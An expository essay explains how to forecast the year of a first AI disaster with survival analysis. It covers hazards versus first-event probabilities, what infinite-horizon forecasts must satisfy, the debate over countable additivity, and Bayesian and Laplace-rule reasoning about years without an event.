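# Forecasting when a rare AI event will first happen, if its chance per period is falling

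## Hazard, survival and the date of a first event

A first-event forecast assigns probabilities to the date on which something happens for the first time. In AI safety the event is usually a disaster, such as the first accident in which an AI system causes at least 50 deaths. The forecaster wants a probability for 2027, another for 2028 and so on, plus a probability that the event happens in none of those years. The tools come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. The arithmetic is short, but people still get it wrong, most often when they believe that the danger per year is falling and want their probabilities for each date to reflect that.

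### An event that happens at most once

Most accident forecasts start from a count of past accidents. An insurer, for example, predicts how many houses will burn next year from how many burned last year. A first event can happen only once, and until it does, the count is zero. Dividing that count by the number of years so far gives a yearly chance of exactly zero, which is not a credible estimate.

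Death, like the first occurrence of an AI event, happens only once, but actuaries forecast it well because they have data on many other people. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted long tend to last longer still, points out that a human mortality table pools millions of lifespans, so one more person's survival to a given age barely changes the estimate. We have no such data on other worlds that built advanced AI, so forecasters have to get their numbers from related kinds of accident, a model of how the danger arises, expert judgement, or just the fact that nothing has happened yet.

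### Writing the threshold down

Whether an AI accident has already killed at least 50 people depends on what counts as an AI accident. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor data caused an automated flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The AI Incident Database lists the crash as *Incident 3*, though its editors note that it is unclear whether MCAS used machine learning or only sophisticated rules. OECD's *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), a machine-labelled entry that does not represent the organisation's official view, classes this crash and a second one five months later as an AI incident with 346 deaths. A forecaster who accepts these classifications would date the first event to 2018. A forecaster concerned only with today's large general-purpose models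 would exclude the 737 MAX and treat the first event as yet to happen.

Forecasters can borrow a definition of the event from legislation. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. Because serious injuries count, this threshold is easier to reach than one based on deaths alone. The incident must involve a frontier model, which the law defines as a broadly trained model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes the 737 MAX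 crashes. It would also exclude a self-driving bus crash that killed 60 passengers, if the bus ran on a small specialised model.

Legal thresholds can also change. When New York passed its own law, the RAISE Act, a comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave its threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The amended text in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* has "fifty people" instead. A forecast of "the first disaster as the RAISE Act defines it" would have changed meaning within months, even though its wording stayed the same.

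The forecast depends heavily on how much harm an event must cause to count. In October 2025 Metaculus, a site that pools its users' forecasts, showed an 80 percent chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage before 2032. The chance was 40 percent for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a survey of such questions posted on the forum LessWrong, shows that they also differ in which causes they count. Both Metaculus questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly and exclude disasters due to human negligence, while some questions on Manifold, where people bet play money, also count deliberate misuse. One reader asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on the tech sector when the Chinese model DeepSeek went viral would count as a disaster. The survey's author found two questions that did not explicitly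 exclude it, though their creators presumably had something more direct in mind.

A usable threshold specifies the amount of harm, the kind of system, the role the system must play in causing the harm, and who decides doubtful cases. Without these, two people can give the same probability but mean different events.

### From hazards to dates

A forecaster can divide the future into periods, such as months, years, model releases or fixed numbers of uses. Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, gives the example of time to conception, which couples measure in menstrual cycles.

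The *hazard* of period n, written hₙ, is the chance that the event happens in that period, given that it has not happened before. The *survival probability*, Sₙ, is the chance that the event has not happened by the end of period n. To reach the end of the third year without a disaster, the world must get through the first year, then through the second given that it got through the first, then through the third given that it got through both. Survival is therefore a product:

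Sₙ = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

It is easy to think that this formula treats the years as independent of one another. It does not, because each hazard is already conditional on the quiet years before it. (Textbooks differ by one step here. Rodríguez's survival function covers only the time before period n, whereas Breheny, in *Hazard functions*, includes period n itself, and the formula above follows him.)

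The *first-event probability*, fₙ, is the chance, seen from today, that the first event falls in period n. For that to happen the world must first arrive at period n without the event, and then the event must occur:

fₙ = hₙ × Sₙ₋₁, with S₀ = 1

The first-event probability for 2030 is the chance a forecaster gives now that the first disaster will happen in 2030. The hazard for 2030 is the chance she would give on New Year's Day 2030 of a disaster that year, if none had happened by then and she had learned nothing else since.

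If the hazards for three successive years are 10, 8 and 6 percent (own calculation), the first-event probability for the first year equals its hazard, 10 percent. The probability of no event before the second year is 0.90, so the first-event probability for that year is 0.90 × 0.08, or 7.2 percent. The probability of no event before the third year is 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828, so the first-event probability for that year is 0.828 × 0.06, or about 5 percent. The probability of survival through all three years is 0.828 × 0.94, or about 78 percent. The three first-event probabilities and the survival probability add up to 100 percent because the event either first happens in one of the three years or happens in none of them. Adding the hazards instead would give a 24 percent chance of an event, which is about two points too high.

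A year's hazard can also be calculated from first-event probabilities, by dividing the probability that the first event happens in that year by the probability that it hasn't happened before then. A forecaster who publishes a first-event probability for every year therefore also implies a hazard for every year, even if unintentionally.

### Continuous time

Nothing happens only at year's end, and many models let the hazard act at every moment. The bridge between the two descriptions is the *cumulative hazard*, H, which is the hazards of successive periods added up. Suppose a year carries a total hazard of 0.10, and cut the year into m equal slices with a hazard of 0.10/m each. Survival through the year is (1 − 0.10/m) multiplied by itself m times. As the slices become thinner, this product approaches e^(−0.10), where e is the constant 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms. The same limit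 holds when the hazard varies over time, and the general formula is:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of how a regulator might slow a leading AI laboratory, applies the formula to loss of control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 per month adds up to 0.12 over twelve months, so the chance of losing control at some point in the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or roughly 11 percent. Conversely, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. A cumulative hazard can exceed one because it is not a probability and has no upper limit. The chance of survival falls towards zero if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, but if it levels off, the chance of survival levels off too, at a value above zero called the never-probability.

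When hazards are small, the exponential of minus their sum is close to the exact survival probability, which is the product of the yearly survival chances. In the three-year example the hazards sum to 0.24, and e^(−0.24) gives a survival of 78.7 percent against the exact 77.8. With three yearly hazards of 50 percent, the approximation gives 22 percent instead of 12.5 (own calculations). Converting each yearly chance to a continuous rate before summing removes this error. Rodríguez derives the chance for a whole period as one minus the exponential of the negative cumulative hazard within it, so a yearly chance of 10 percent corresponds to a continuous rate of about 0.105 a year.

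### Why falling dates do not show a falling hazard

The probabilities in a list of possible dates for a first event can shrink from year to year even if the forecaster doesn't expect the world to become safer. Missing this is the most common error in reading these forecasts. The table (own calculation, in percent) compares the three-year example with two others.

| | Constant: hazard | Constant: first-event probability | Falling: hazard | Falling: first-event probability | Rising: hazard | Rising: first-event probability |
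|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Year 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Year 3 | 10 | 8.1 | 6 | 5.0 | 11 | 8.9 |
| No event by the end of year 3 | | 72.9 | | 77.8 | | 71.7 |

With a constant hazard of 10 percent per year, the probability that the first event happens in a given year falls from 10 percent in the first year to 9 percent in the second and 8.1 percent in the third. It falls because the event may already have happened in an earlier year. If the event hasn't happened by the start of the third year, its chance of happening that year is still 10 percent. The first-event probabilities fall even in the last pair of columns, where the hazard rises. For the first-event probability to rise from one year to the next, the hazard has to rise from h to more than h/(1 − h). If h is 10 percent, the next year's hazard has to be more than 11.1 percent.

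Human mortality shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Breheny plots American deaths in 1960 by age. The number of deaths peaks late in life and then drops because few people live long enough to die at 100. The hazard keeps rising through the oldest ages, so the drop in deaths doesn't mean that a centenarian is safer than a man of 75.

A constant hazard is also memoryless, meaning that the time already waited does not affect the time still to wait. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the results of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, roughly fit this pattern on one suite of tasks, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that completes 80 percent of tasks of some length should then complete 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent, of tasks three times as long. More of its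 runs would fail in the first third of the long task than in the last third, because fewer runs reach the last third.

The distinction between hazard and first-event probability matters less for rarer events. At a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, survival after 50 years is still about 95 percent, and the first-event probability has fallen only from 0.1 to 0.095 percent (own calculation). The two are then practically the same number, so if a forecaster's yearly probabilities of a first event halve within a decade, the underlying hazard has halved too. They differ substantially when the cumulative hazard is large, as it often is in forecasts of AI accidents.

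The probability that a first event happens in a given year can differ widely from that year's hazard, as a betting market shows. In October 2025 Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, which counts each death as $10 million so that 100 deaths also meet the threshold, gave cumulative chances of 25 percent by the end of 2026, 45 by 2027, 54 by 2028, 62 by 2029 and 71 by 2030. Subtracting each figure from the next gives first-event probabilities of 20, 9, 8 and 9 percent for 2027 to 2030, so the first incident is less than half as likely to happen in 2030 as in 2027. Dividing each probability by the chance of reaching that year without an incident gives hazards of about 27, 16, 17 and 24 percent (own calculation). By the market's prices, 2030 is therefore nearly as dangerous as 2027 if no incident has happened before then. Few people trade in this market, and a point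 or two of noise in a price noticeably changes the later hazards, so these figures are useful for little beyond illustrating the calculation.

*Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* uses the peak of a probability curve over dates to identify 2027 to 2030 as the most likely years for an extreme AI catastrophe, assuming one happens this century. That is fine as a statement about dates, but it doesn't establish whether the hazard peaks in those years. Even under a constant hazard, the most likely single year for a first event is always the next one.

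A forecaster who states a falling hazard needs a separate reason for it. One is that years without an event make high estimates of the danger less credible. This lowers the *effective hazard*, the forecaster's estimate after averaging over their uncertainty, even if the *underlying hazard*, the actual hazard in the world, stays the same. Another is that safety work reduces the danger itself. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of AI capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The hazard may instead hold steady or rise because AI systems become more capable or more widely used. In the same model's baseline, which has no slowdown, three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months of a rapid rise in capability.

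## What any forecast over endless periods must satisfy

Forecasters who disagree about whether the danger is falling must still follow the same arithmetic, which becomes stricter when the forecast has no end date. Many people say that an AI disaster will happen "sooner or later", or that it may never happen. Either claim commits them to a view about every future year, including distant years that few people forecast directly.

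### First-event probabilities have to shrink

Over the first N periods, the first-event probabilities and the survival probability add up to 1, as in the three-year example. The first-event probabilities alone therefore never total more than 1, however many periods the forecaster includes:

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … ≤ 1

Only a limited number of periods can therefore have a sizeable probability. If 21 years each had a 5 percent chance of containing the first event, the chances would add up to 105 percent. In general, at most 1/p periods can have a first-event probability of p or more. Because this holds for any p above zero, however small, the probabilities must tend to zero. They don't have to fall from the start. A forecaster who thinks today's systems are too weak to cause a disaster can put her largest probabilities in the 2040s.

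It also follows that nobody can hold the first disaster to be equally likely in every future year. If each year had the same positive probability, enough of them together would exceed 100 percent. If each year had probability zero, the total would be zero and the event would never happen. (This last step depends on a rule about infinite sums that some philosophers reject, as discussed below.)

A uniform forecast is possible over a limited window, but it implies a steeply rising hazard, meaning the chance of a first disaster in a given year if none has happened before. If someone is certain that the first disaster will come within 50 years and gives each year 2 percent, the hazard is 2 percent in the first year, 4 percent in the 26th and 100 percent in the 50th, because by then only one year is left (own calculation).

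### When a falling hazard leaves a chance of "never"

The event has a positive probability of never happening exactly when the hazards have a finite sum and none of them equals 1. So even if the hazard keeps falling towards zero, the event will eventually happen with probability 1 if the hazards have an infinite sum.

If the sum of the hazards grows without limit, the probability of survival falls to zero, so the event is certain to happen eventually. This follows because 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), and the same result holds in continuous time.

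Now suppose the sum is finite. Then from some period onwards, the remaining hazards total less than one half. If the event hasn't happened before that period, the chance that it ever happens is at most that total, so the chance that it never happens is more than one half. The chance of reaching that period without the event is also positive, because none of the earlier hazards is 1. The never-probability is the product of these two chances, so it is positive.

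If the hazard in period n is 1/(n + 1), the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the chances of getting through each period are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. In the product of these chances, each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the chance of getting through the first n periods is Sₙ = 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero as n grows, so the event is certain to happen eventually. The median wait is one period, because the event has a one-half chance of happening in the first. The mean wait is S₀ + S₁ + S₂ + …, because each period adds to the wait only if the event has not happened before it. This sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. These are the hazards of Laplace's rule of succession, an 1814 formula for the chance that an unbroken run ends at the next trial. Ord notes the same combination of a finite median and an infinite mean.

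If the hazard is 1/(n + 1)² instead, the chance that period n passes without the event is n(n + 2)/(n + 1)². Multiplying these chances over the first n periods gives Sₙ = (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which falls towards one half as n grows, so the probability that the event never happens is 50 percent. The table compares the two cases (own calculation, in percent).

| Period | Hazard 1/(n + 1) | Survival | Hazard 1/(n + 1)² | Survival |
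|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 60 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 50.5 |

In a footnote on continuous hazards that fall as a power of time, Ord says a hazard can't fall faster than 1/t, because on the standard definition the cumulative hazard must rise without bound. If one drops that requirement, the object has some chance of lasting forever, and this chance grows the longer it has already lasted. With hazards of 1/(n + 1)², for example, the probability of "never" rises from 50 percent at the start to 91 percent after nine periods without the event (own calculation). Ord adds that the mean and median lifespans both become infinite. The mean is always infinite in this case, but the median is infinite only if the probability of "never" is at least one half.

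Two forecasts can be identical for decades and still differ on whether the event might never happen. Suppose the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and falls by a tenth of its value every year. The hazards sum to 2, and the probability that the event never happens is about 12 percent. If the hazard halves every year instead, that probability is about 65 percent (own calculations). If the hazard falls by a tenth every year but stops at a floor of 1 percent, the forecast matches the first one for 29 years, but the sum is infinite and the event is certain to happen eventually. So we can't tell from a forecast that ends in 2050 whether the forecaster believes the event might never happen. She has to say what happens to the hazard afterwards, or directly give "never" a positive probability, which implies that the hazards have a finite sum.

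### The expected total of the announced hazards

A forecaster announces her hazard at the start of each year and stops once the event has happened. She then adds up the hazards she announced, including the one for the year of the event. How large should she expect this total to be?

She announces a hazard for year n only if the world gets that far without the event, which has probability Sₙ₋₁. On average, year n therefore adds hₙ × Sₙ₋₁ to her total. This is the first-event probability fₙ. Summing over all years gives:

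expected total = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + … = probability that the event ever happens ≤ 1

The result also holds if she changes her hazards in response to news, as long as each hazard is her actual probability of the event that year. By her own probabilities, the chance that she announces a hazard for a given year and the event then happens that year equals the average amount that the year adds to her total.

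Forecasting a 20 percent chance every year until the event happens implies that it is certain to happen eventually, after an average wait of five years. The forecasts therefore add up to 1 on average, as they should. The total in a single history can be much smaller or larger. It is 0.2 if the event happens in the first year and 2.4 if it happens in the twelfth.

A total above 1 is therefore not a contradiction. On her own forecast of 20 percent a year, there was a 33 percent chance of five quiet years, after which her sixth figure would take the total above 1. There was an 11 percent chance of ten quiet years, which bring the total to 2, and about a 1 percent chance of twenty, which bring it to 4. After twenty quiet years, either the world has been very lucky or her figure was too high. If the true chance was 5 percent a year, the average wait would be twenty years and her total would average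 4 by the time the event happened (own calculations), so a running total can help to test a forecaster.

The identity also rules out some combinations of opinions. Someone who thinks the disaster has an even chance of never happening must expect the yearly probabilities she announces to total 0.5, so she cannot plan to announce 20 percent every year until it happens. Her probabilities have to fall over time. If she announces 1/(n + 1)² in year n, her expected total is exactly 0.5, and the actual total would stay below 0.65 even if the disaster never happened (own calculation).

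### De Finetti's lottery and Kelly's complaint

Some of these proofs use *countable additivity*. This rule says that if no two outcomes in a list can both happen, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities, even if the list is endless. Everyone accepts the rule for finite lists, but some dispute it for endless ones. The finite version is enough to show that first-event probabilities sum to at most 1 and tend to zero, because that proof considers only N periods at a time. The infinite version is needed to show that the probability of "never" is 1 minus the sum of all the first-event probabilities.

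Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who treated probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, rejected countable additivity because of a lottery. *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery* (Bartha 2004) describes the lottery as having one ticket for every positive whole number, each equally likely to win. Such a lottery seems conceivable, but countable additivity rules it out. One ticket is certain to win, so the tickets' probabilities must add up to 1, but they add up to infinity if each has the same positive probability and to zero if each has probability zero. De Finetti kept the equal chances by giving each ticket probability zero and dropping the rule. He found it strange that a purely formal axiom should oblige anyone to put nearly all the probability on some finite set of tickets.

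The philosopher Kevin Kelly made a similar complaint in 1996 about scientific hypotheses. Suppose each report is either a 1 or a 0. Countable additivity implies that if the universal claim "every report will be a 1" is false, the first 0 is far more likely to come within some finite stretch of reports than after it. Kelly asked why we should believe that. He accepted it when we know that the trials are independent and have the same chances, but not otherwise.

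His example is equivalent to a first-event forecast. A 1 stands for a quiet year and a 0 for a year with a disaster, so the probability that the first 0 comes in report n is our fₙ, and the universal claim is our "never", meaning that no disaster ever comes. In these terms, the complaint is that a forecaster has to expect the first disaster early rather than late, even if she knows nothing about when it will come.

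But "early" is a weak word here, because the rule sets no particular date. It only requires that, for any share of the probability below 100 percent, such as 99 percent, there be some year by which that share is used up. The forecaster may choose the year 2100 or the year one million. With a hazard of 1/(n + 1) in period n, 99 percent is used up by period 99, but she could spread the same probabilities over a span a thousand times as long. Kelly is right that countable additivity excludes complete indifference over an endless future, but it barely constrains a forecast for this century.

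### The betting defence

The usual defence of countable additivity is a Dutch Book argument. A *Dutch Book* is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but together lose her money whatever happens. Bartha draws the argument for this case from Colin Howson and Peter Urbach's 1993 book on Bayesian reasoning and a 1999 paper by Jon Williamson.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that a disaster will happen one day but gives every single year probability zero. A ticket that pays $1 if the first disaster comes in 2027 is then worth nothing to her, so she should be willing to give it away, along with the tickets for 2028, 2029 and every later year. If she gives them all away, she is certain to lose $1, because exactly one will pay. If she isn't certain that a disaster will happen, an opponent can also sell her a ticket that pays $1 if one ever does, at the price she thinks fair. She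 then loses the difference, in dollars, between her probability that a disaster ever happens and the sum of her yearly probabilities, whether or not one happens.

A person who gives a ticket away can lose but can't win, so one might doubt that she must accept the deal. Easwaran's *Why Countable Additivity?* also points out that if people must accept bets at exactly fair prices, Williamson's reasoning supports adding up probabilities even over collections too large to list, such as all the points on a line. This would rule out ordinary continuous distributions, and hardly anyone accepts that.

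Easwaran's solution, taken from Brian Skyrms, is to require only that people accept bets at prices better than fair. The opponent can then pay the forecaster 1/3 of a dollar for the first ticket, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third and so on. She receives 50 cents in total but has to pay out $1. If there were too many tickets to list, the bonuses would add up to an infinite amount and the strategy would fail. The argument therefore supports countable additivity but nothing stronger.

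De Finetti knew about the betting argument but was not persuaded by it. Howson (2008), who had earlier defended the argument with Urbach, argues in *De Finetti, countable additivity, consistency and coherence* that de Finetti rejected it because countable additivity conflicted with his intuitions about how far a genuine requirement of consistency can reach. De Finetti often called such requirements logical, but he never tried to relate them to deductive logic and its notion of consistency.

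Howson (2024) explains in *Beyond finite additivity* why de Finetti rejected the Dutch Book argument for countable additivity. A Dutch Book argument assumes that bets which are fair one at a time are also fair as a package. De Finetti thought this strictly false, because people dislike risk, but close enough to the truth when the bets are few and small. The arguments for the ordinary axioms need at most three bets, but the argument for countable additivity needs infinitely many, and he thought that calling such a package fair assumes the point in dispute. He therefore called a set of probabilities coherent if no *finite* set of bets guarantees a loss. The infinite lottery passes this test, because an opponent has to buy every ticket to be sure of winning.

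Infinite packages of bets are also suspect because they can inflict a sure loss on people who obey the rule. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* recounts an example by Vann McGee that uses repeated tosses of a fair coin. The first bet wins £3 if the first toss is tails and loses £1 if it is heads. The second loses £4 if the first toss is tails, wins £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss, and is otherwise called off. The third loses £12 if the first tails comes on the second toss, wins £32 if it comes on the third, and is otherwise called off. The bets continue in this way, each with an expected profit of £1, yet someone who takes them all loses £1 whatever the coin does. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded that a loss from infinitely many bets is no sign of irrationality.

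McGee's bets guarantee a loss only because their stakes grow without limit. Lopez-Wild shows that nobody who obeys countable additivity can be sure of losing on a package of bets if its expected winnings at each finite stage approach those of the whole, as they do when the running total stays within a fixed bound. Someone whose probabilities are finitely but not countably additive can still be sure of losing on such a package. One-dollar tickets on the year of the first disaster meet this condition, so McGee's example is no defense for the forecaster who gave her tickets away. She can still reply, as de Finetti did, that no infinite package of bets should count.

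### Objections to the lottery that do not need bets

Giving up the rule also causes trouble even when no one is betting. Howson discusses an example by the mathematician Lester Dubins that applies directly to first events. A forecaster considers two hypotheses about the year of the first disaster and gives each 50 percent. Under the coin hypothesis, the hazard is one half every year. Under the lottery hypothesis, the year is drawn from de Finetti's lottery. If the disaster happens in year 7, she becomes certain of the coin hypothesis, because that year had a chance of 1 in 128 under the coin hypothesis and zero under the lottery hypothesis. Any other year would lead her to the same conclusion. She therefore knows today that the disaster, whenever it happens, will make her certain of a hypothesis she now gives only 50 percent, even though both hypotheses imply that the disaster will happen.

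De Finetti admitted that results like this look strange but thought them "paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". Howson regards this one as a real inconsistency. To block it, he proposes a rule weaker than countable additivity, under which if each statement in an endless list has probability one, so does the statement that they are all true. If a forecaster is certain that the first disaster won't come in 2027, certain that it won't come in 2028, and so on for every year, Howson's rule requires her to be certain that it will never come. The rule excludes the lottery, and Howson leaves open whether to accept countable additivity in full.

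Easwaran draws a stronger conclusion from the same two lotteries. Every ticket has a better chance in the coin lottery than in de Finetti's, so every holder would rather be in the coin lottery. But only one ticket wins in either lottery, and a change of odds that helps some holders ought to hurt others. He infers that de Finetti's assignment isn't a probability, and the same reasoning applies to any assignment that violates countable additivity.

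### Whether a first event is like the lottery

Bartha tries to keep the lottery without violating countable additivity. He suggests that a person may have no probability for "ticket 7 wins" taken alone, because zero is too low and any positive number is too high. She can still compare two tickets by a *relative betting quotient*. For outcomes A and B, this is the number k at which she thinks it fair to receive k dollars if A happens and pay one dollar if B happens. If k is 1, she regards the two as equally likely. Any two tickets in the lottery have a quotient of 1, but no quotient relates a single ticket to "some ticket wins". On this account, countable additivity isn't violated because the tickets have no probabilities to add up.

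Bartha finds that the symmetry of the lottery doesn't carry over to Kelly's sequence of reports. This suggests that a forecaster can't compare years in the same way, calling any two equally likely to contain the first disaster without giving either a probability. In the lottery we know that one ticket will win, whereas a 0 may never appear in the reports. The reports also come in order, so "the first 0 is report 100" implies that the 99 reports before it were all 1s, while "the first 0 is report 2" implies only that report 1 was a 1.

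If we know nothing that distinguishes one report from another, we may say that a 0 is as likely in report 2 as in report 100, but it doesn't follow that the *first* 0 is. Similarly, not knowing which years are more dangerous supports at most an equal chance of an AI disaster in each year. If the years are also independent, the hazard is constant, and the first disaster is less likely to happen in any given year than in the year before it.

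Bartha adds that a forecaster who still treats all the dates alike is making a strong assumption about how the reports arise. She might suppose that somebody holds a de Finetti lottery and reports a 0 only for the winning number, or that somebody writes down 1s forever. She has to rule out that the reports come from coin tosses. In effect, she is almost certain that no early 0 will appear, so no finite run of 1s can strengthen her belief that all the reports will be 1s.

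This seems to me the best answer to Kelly, because it also works for someone who distrusts infinite bets. A forecaster of AI disasters has reasons, though rough ones, to think that the chance in each year depends on what people build and how they use it, but no reason to think that someone drew the date from an endless lottery.

### What giving up the rule would cost

A forecaster who gives up countable additivity anyway first loses the link between her hazards and the probability of "never". If her hazard in year n is 1/(n + 1)², the probability of survival levels off at 50 percent. Countable additivity would require her to give "never" that full 50 percent. Without it, she may give "never" only 25 percent and put the other 25 percent on the disaster happening, but later than any year she can name. Every hazard and every yearly probability stays the same, so nobody could detect the difference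 from her published figures.

In the extreme case, she gives every year a hazard of zero and is still certain that the disaster will happen. Her hazards then add up to zero, though their expected total should equal her probability that the disaster ever happens, which is 1. If a government asked her how likely the disaster was before any given date, she would always answer zero.

The forecaster who put 25 percent on an unnameable later date also learns less from years without the event. After 99 such years, she gives "never" a probability of 49.5 percent, and this never exceeds 50 percent however long the record grows. A forecaster with the same hazards who keeps the rule gives "never" 99 percent after those 99 years, and this approaches 100 percent as the record grows (own calculations).

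Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, prove a general result of this kind about a forecaster who gives a positive probability to each law on some list, where a law is a complete pattern such as "always quiet". They ask whether data that fit a law will make her nearly certain that some law holds and, assuming one does, nearly certain which. Under their assumptions, she can count on both exactly when her probabilities are countably additive. Otherwise, she may still have one of the two.

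These losses do not affect forecasts with an end date. Pomatto and Sandroni also show that, with or without the rule, such a forecaster will become confident about any bounded stretch of the future after seeing enough data that fit a pattern. In the example, after 99 quiet years, both forecasters put the chance of a disaster in the next thousand years below 1 percent (own calculation). They disagree only about forecasts with no end date.

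## The view that the chance falls because nothing has happened yet

A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance of a disaster should lower her estimate a little after each year without one. Such years are more common in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so each is some evidence that she lives in a safe one. Her initial uncertainty is enough to make the estimate fall, whether or not safety work is succeeding.

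### Three possible hazards

Suppose a forecaster thinks the underlying hazard is constant at 0.1, 1 or 10 percent a year and finds the three equally likely. Her effective hazard for the first year is their average, 3.7 percent. If the year passes without the event, she uses Bayes's theorem to revise her probabilities, multiplying each by the chance of no event under that hazard (99.9, 99 or 90 percent) and rescaling the results to add up to 100 percent. The table (own calculation, in percent) shows the results if she repeats this after each year without the event.

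| Quiet years so far | Probability that the hazard is 0.1 | Probability that it is 1 | Probability that it is 10 | Effective hazard for the next year | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 3.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 44 | 40 | 16 | 2.0 | 75 |
| 20 | 51 | 43 | 6 | 1.1 | 64 |
| 50 | 61 | 39 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 52 |
| 100 | 71 | 29 | under 0.01 | 0.4 | 42 |

After 50 years without the event, the forecaster has all but ruled out the 10 percent case. Her effective hazard has therefore fallen to about 0.5 percent, even though no underlying hazard has changed.

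She can already use 0.5 percent as her hazard for the 51st year. With the hazard falling over time, her chance of a disaster within the 50 years is about 48 percent. Holding the 3.7 percent average fixed would give 85 percent, which is too high because it keeps giving the 10 percent case its original weight after years without a disaster have made that case very unlikely. If the hazard is 10 percent, the disaster almost certainly happens within 50 years, and more likely than not within the first seven. But she gives that case only one chance in three, so it can add at most 33 percentage points to her total. The 1 percent case adds another 13 points and the 0.1 percent case less than 2 (own calculations).

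When the underlying hazard is constant, the effective hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of her probability distribution for the underlying hazard, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. In the example the variance is about 0.002, so the effective hazard falls by about 0.2 percentage points in the first year, from 3.7 to 3.5 percent. A forecaster who is certain that the hazard is 3.7 percent has a variance of zero, so her estimate doesn't change after years without an event. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the effective hazard this year but differ by a factor of seven on what it will be in 50 years, only because one is more certain of the underlying hazard.

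Years without the event rule out large hazards faster than small ones. Each such year multiplies the odds of a 1 percent annual hazard against a 10 percent one by 1.1, so the odds double in about seven years. Doubling the odds of 0.1 percent against 1 percent takes about 77 years. The record for AI is short. Four years without the event, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, would lower the effective hazard only from 3.7 to 2.9 percent (own calculations). Most of the decline this view predicts is therefore still to come, and it will happen only if the event still doesn't occur.

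If the disaster happens in the first year, the same reasoning raises the probability of the 10 percent case to 90 percent and the effective hazard for a second disaster to about 9 percent (own calculation). This assumes that nobody responds to the first disaster by making AI systems safer.

### Laplace's rule

The choice of three hazards is arbitrary. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace allowed every value between 0 and 1 and treated them all as equally likely. Zabell's history of the resulting formula, *The Rule of Succession* (1989), covers its derivation and the long dispute over it.

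If the hazard is p, the chance of n quiet periods in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/(n + 1). The average chance of n + 1 quiet periods is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a run of n quiet periods continues for one more, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). So:

effective hazard after n quiet periods = 1/(n + 2)

For a longer stretch, she divides the chance of n + m quiet periods by the chance of n, which gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Therefore:

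chance of the event within the next m periods = m/(n + m + 1)

After 50 years without the event, the rule gives a 1.9 percent chance that it will happen in the next year and a 49.5 percent chance that it will happen in the next 50. After any long period without the event, the chance of another equally long period without it is roughly even.

Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. Zabell thinks this passage may have brought him more ridicule than anything else he wrote. One objection was that a hazard spread evenly between 0 and 1 is a "probability of a probability", and nobody could say what that meant. A finite version of the rule, published by Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier in 1799 and derived again by the philosopher C. D. Broad in 1918, avoids this problem. It uses an urn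 with a fixed number of black and white balls, where every possible mix of the two is equally likely and balls are drawn without being put back. The formula for the next draw is exactly Laplace's, however many balls the urn holds.

In the AI case, the urn is a century and each ball is a year. A forecaster arrives at Laplace's rule if she thinks the order of quiet and disastrous years doesn't matter and every number of disastrous years from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She doesn't need to assume a hidden "true hazard". But the rule commits her to a 50 percent hazard in the first year and about an even chance that at least half the years of the century will contain a disaster. Few people who forecast AI disasters are that pessimistic. The rule's answer also changes if she counts in months instead of years.

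Broad noticed that Laplace's rule also gives zero probability to the event never happening, however long the quiet record. Critics took this as a serious objection to Laplace's whole approach. After n quiet periods, the chance that every period through period N will be quiet is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which goes to zero as N grows. After 50 quiet years, for example, the chance that the first thousand years will all be quiet is only about 5 percent.

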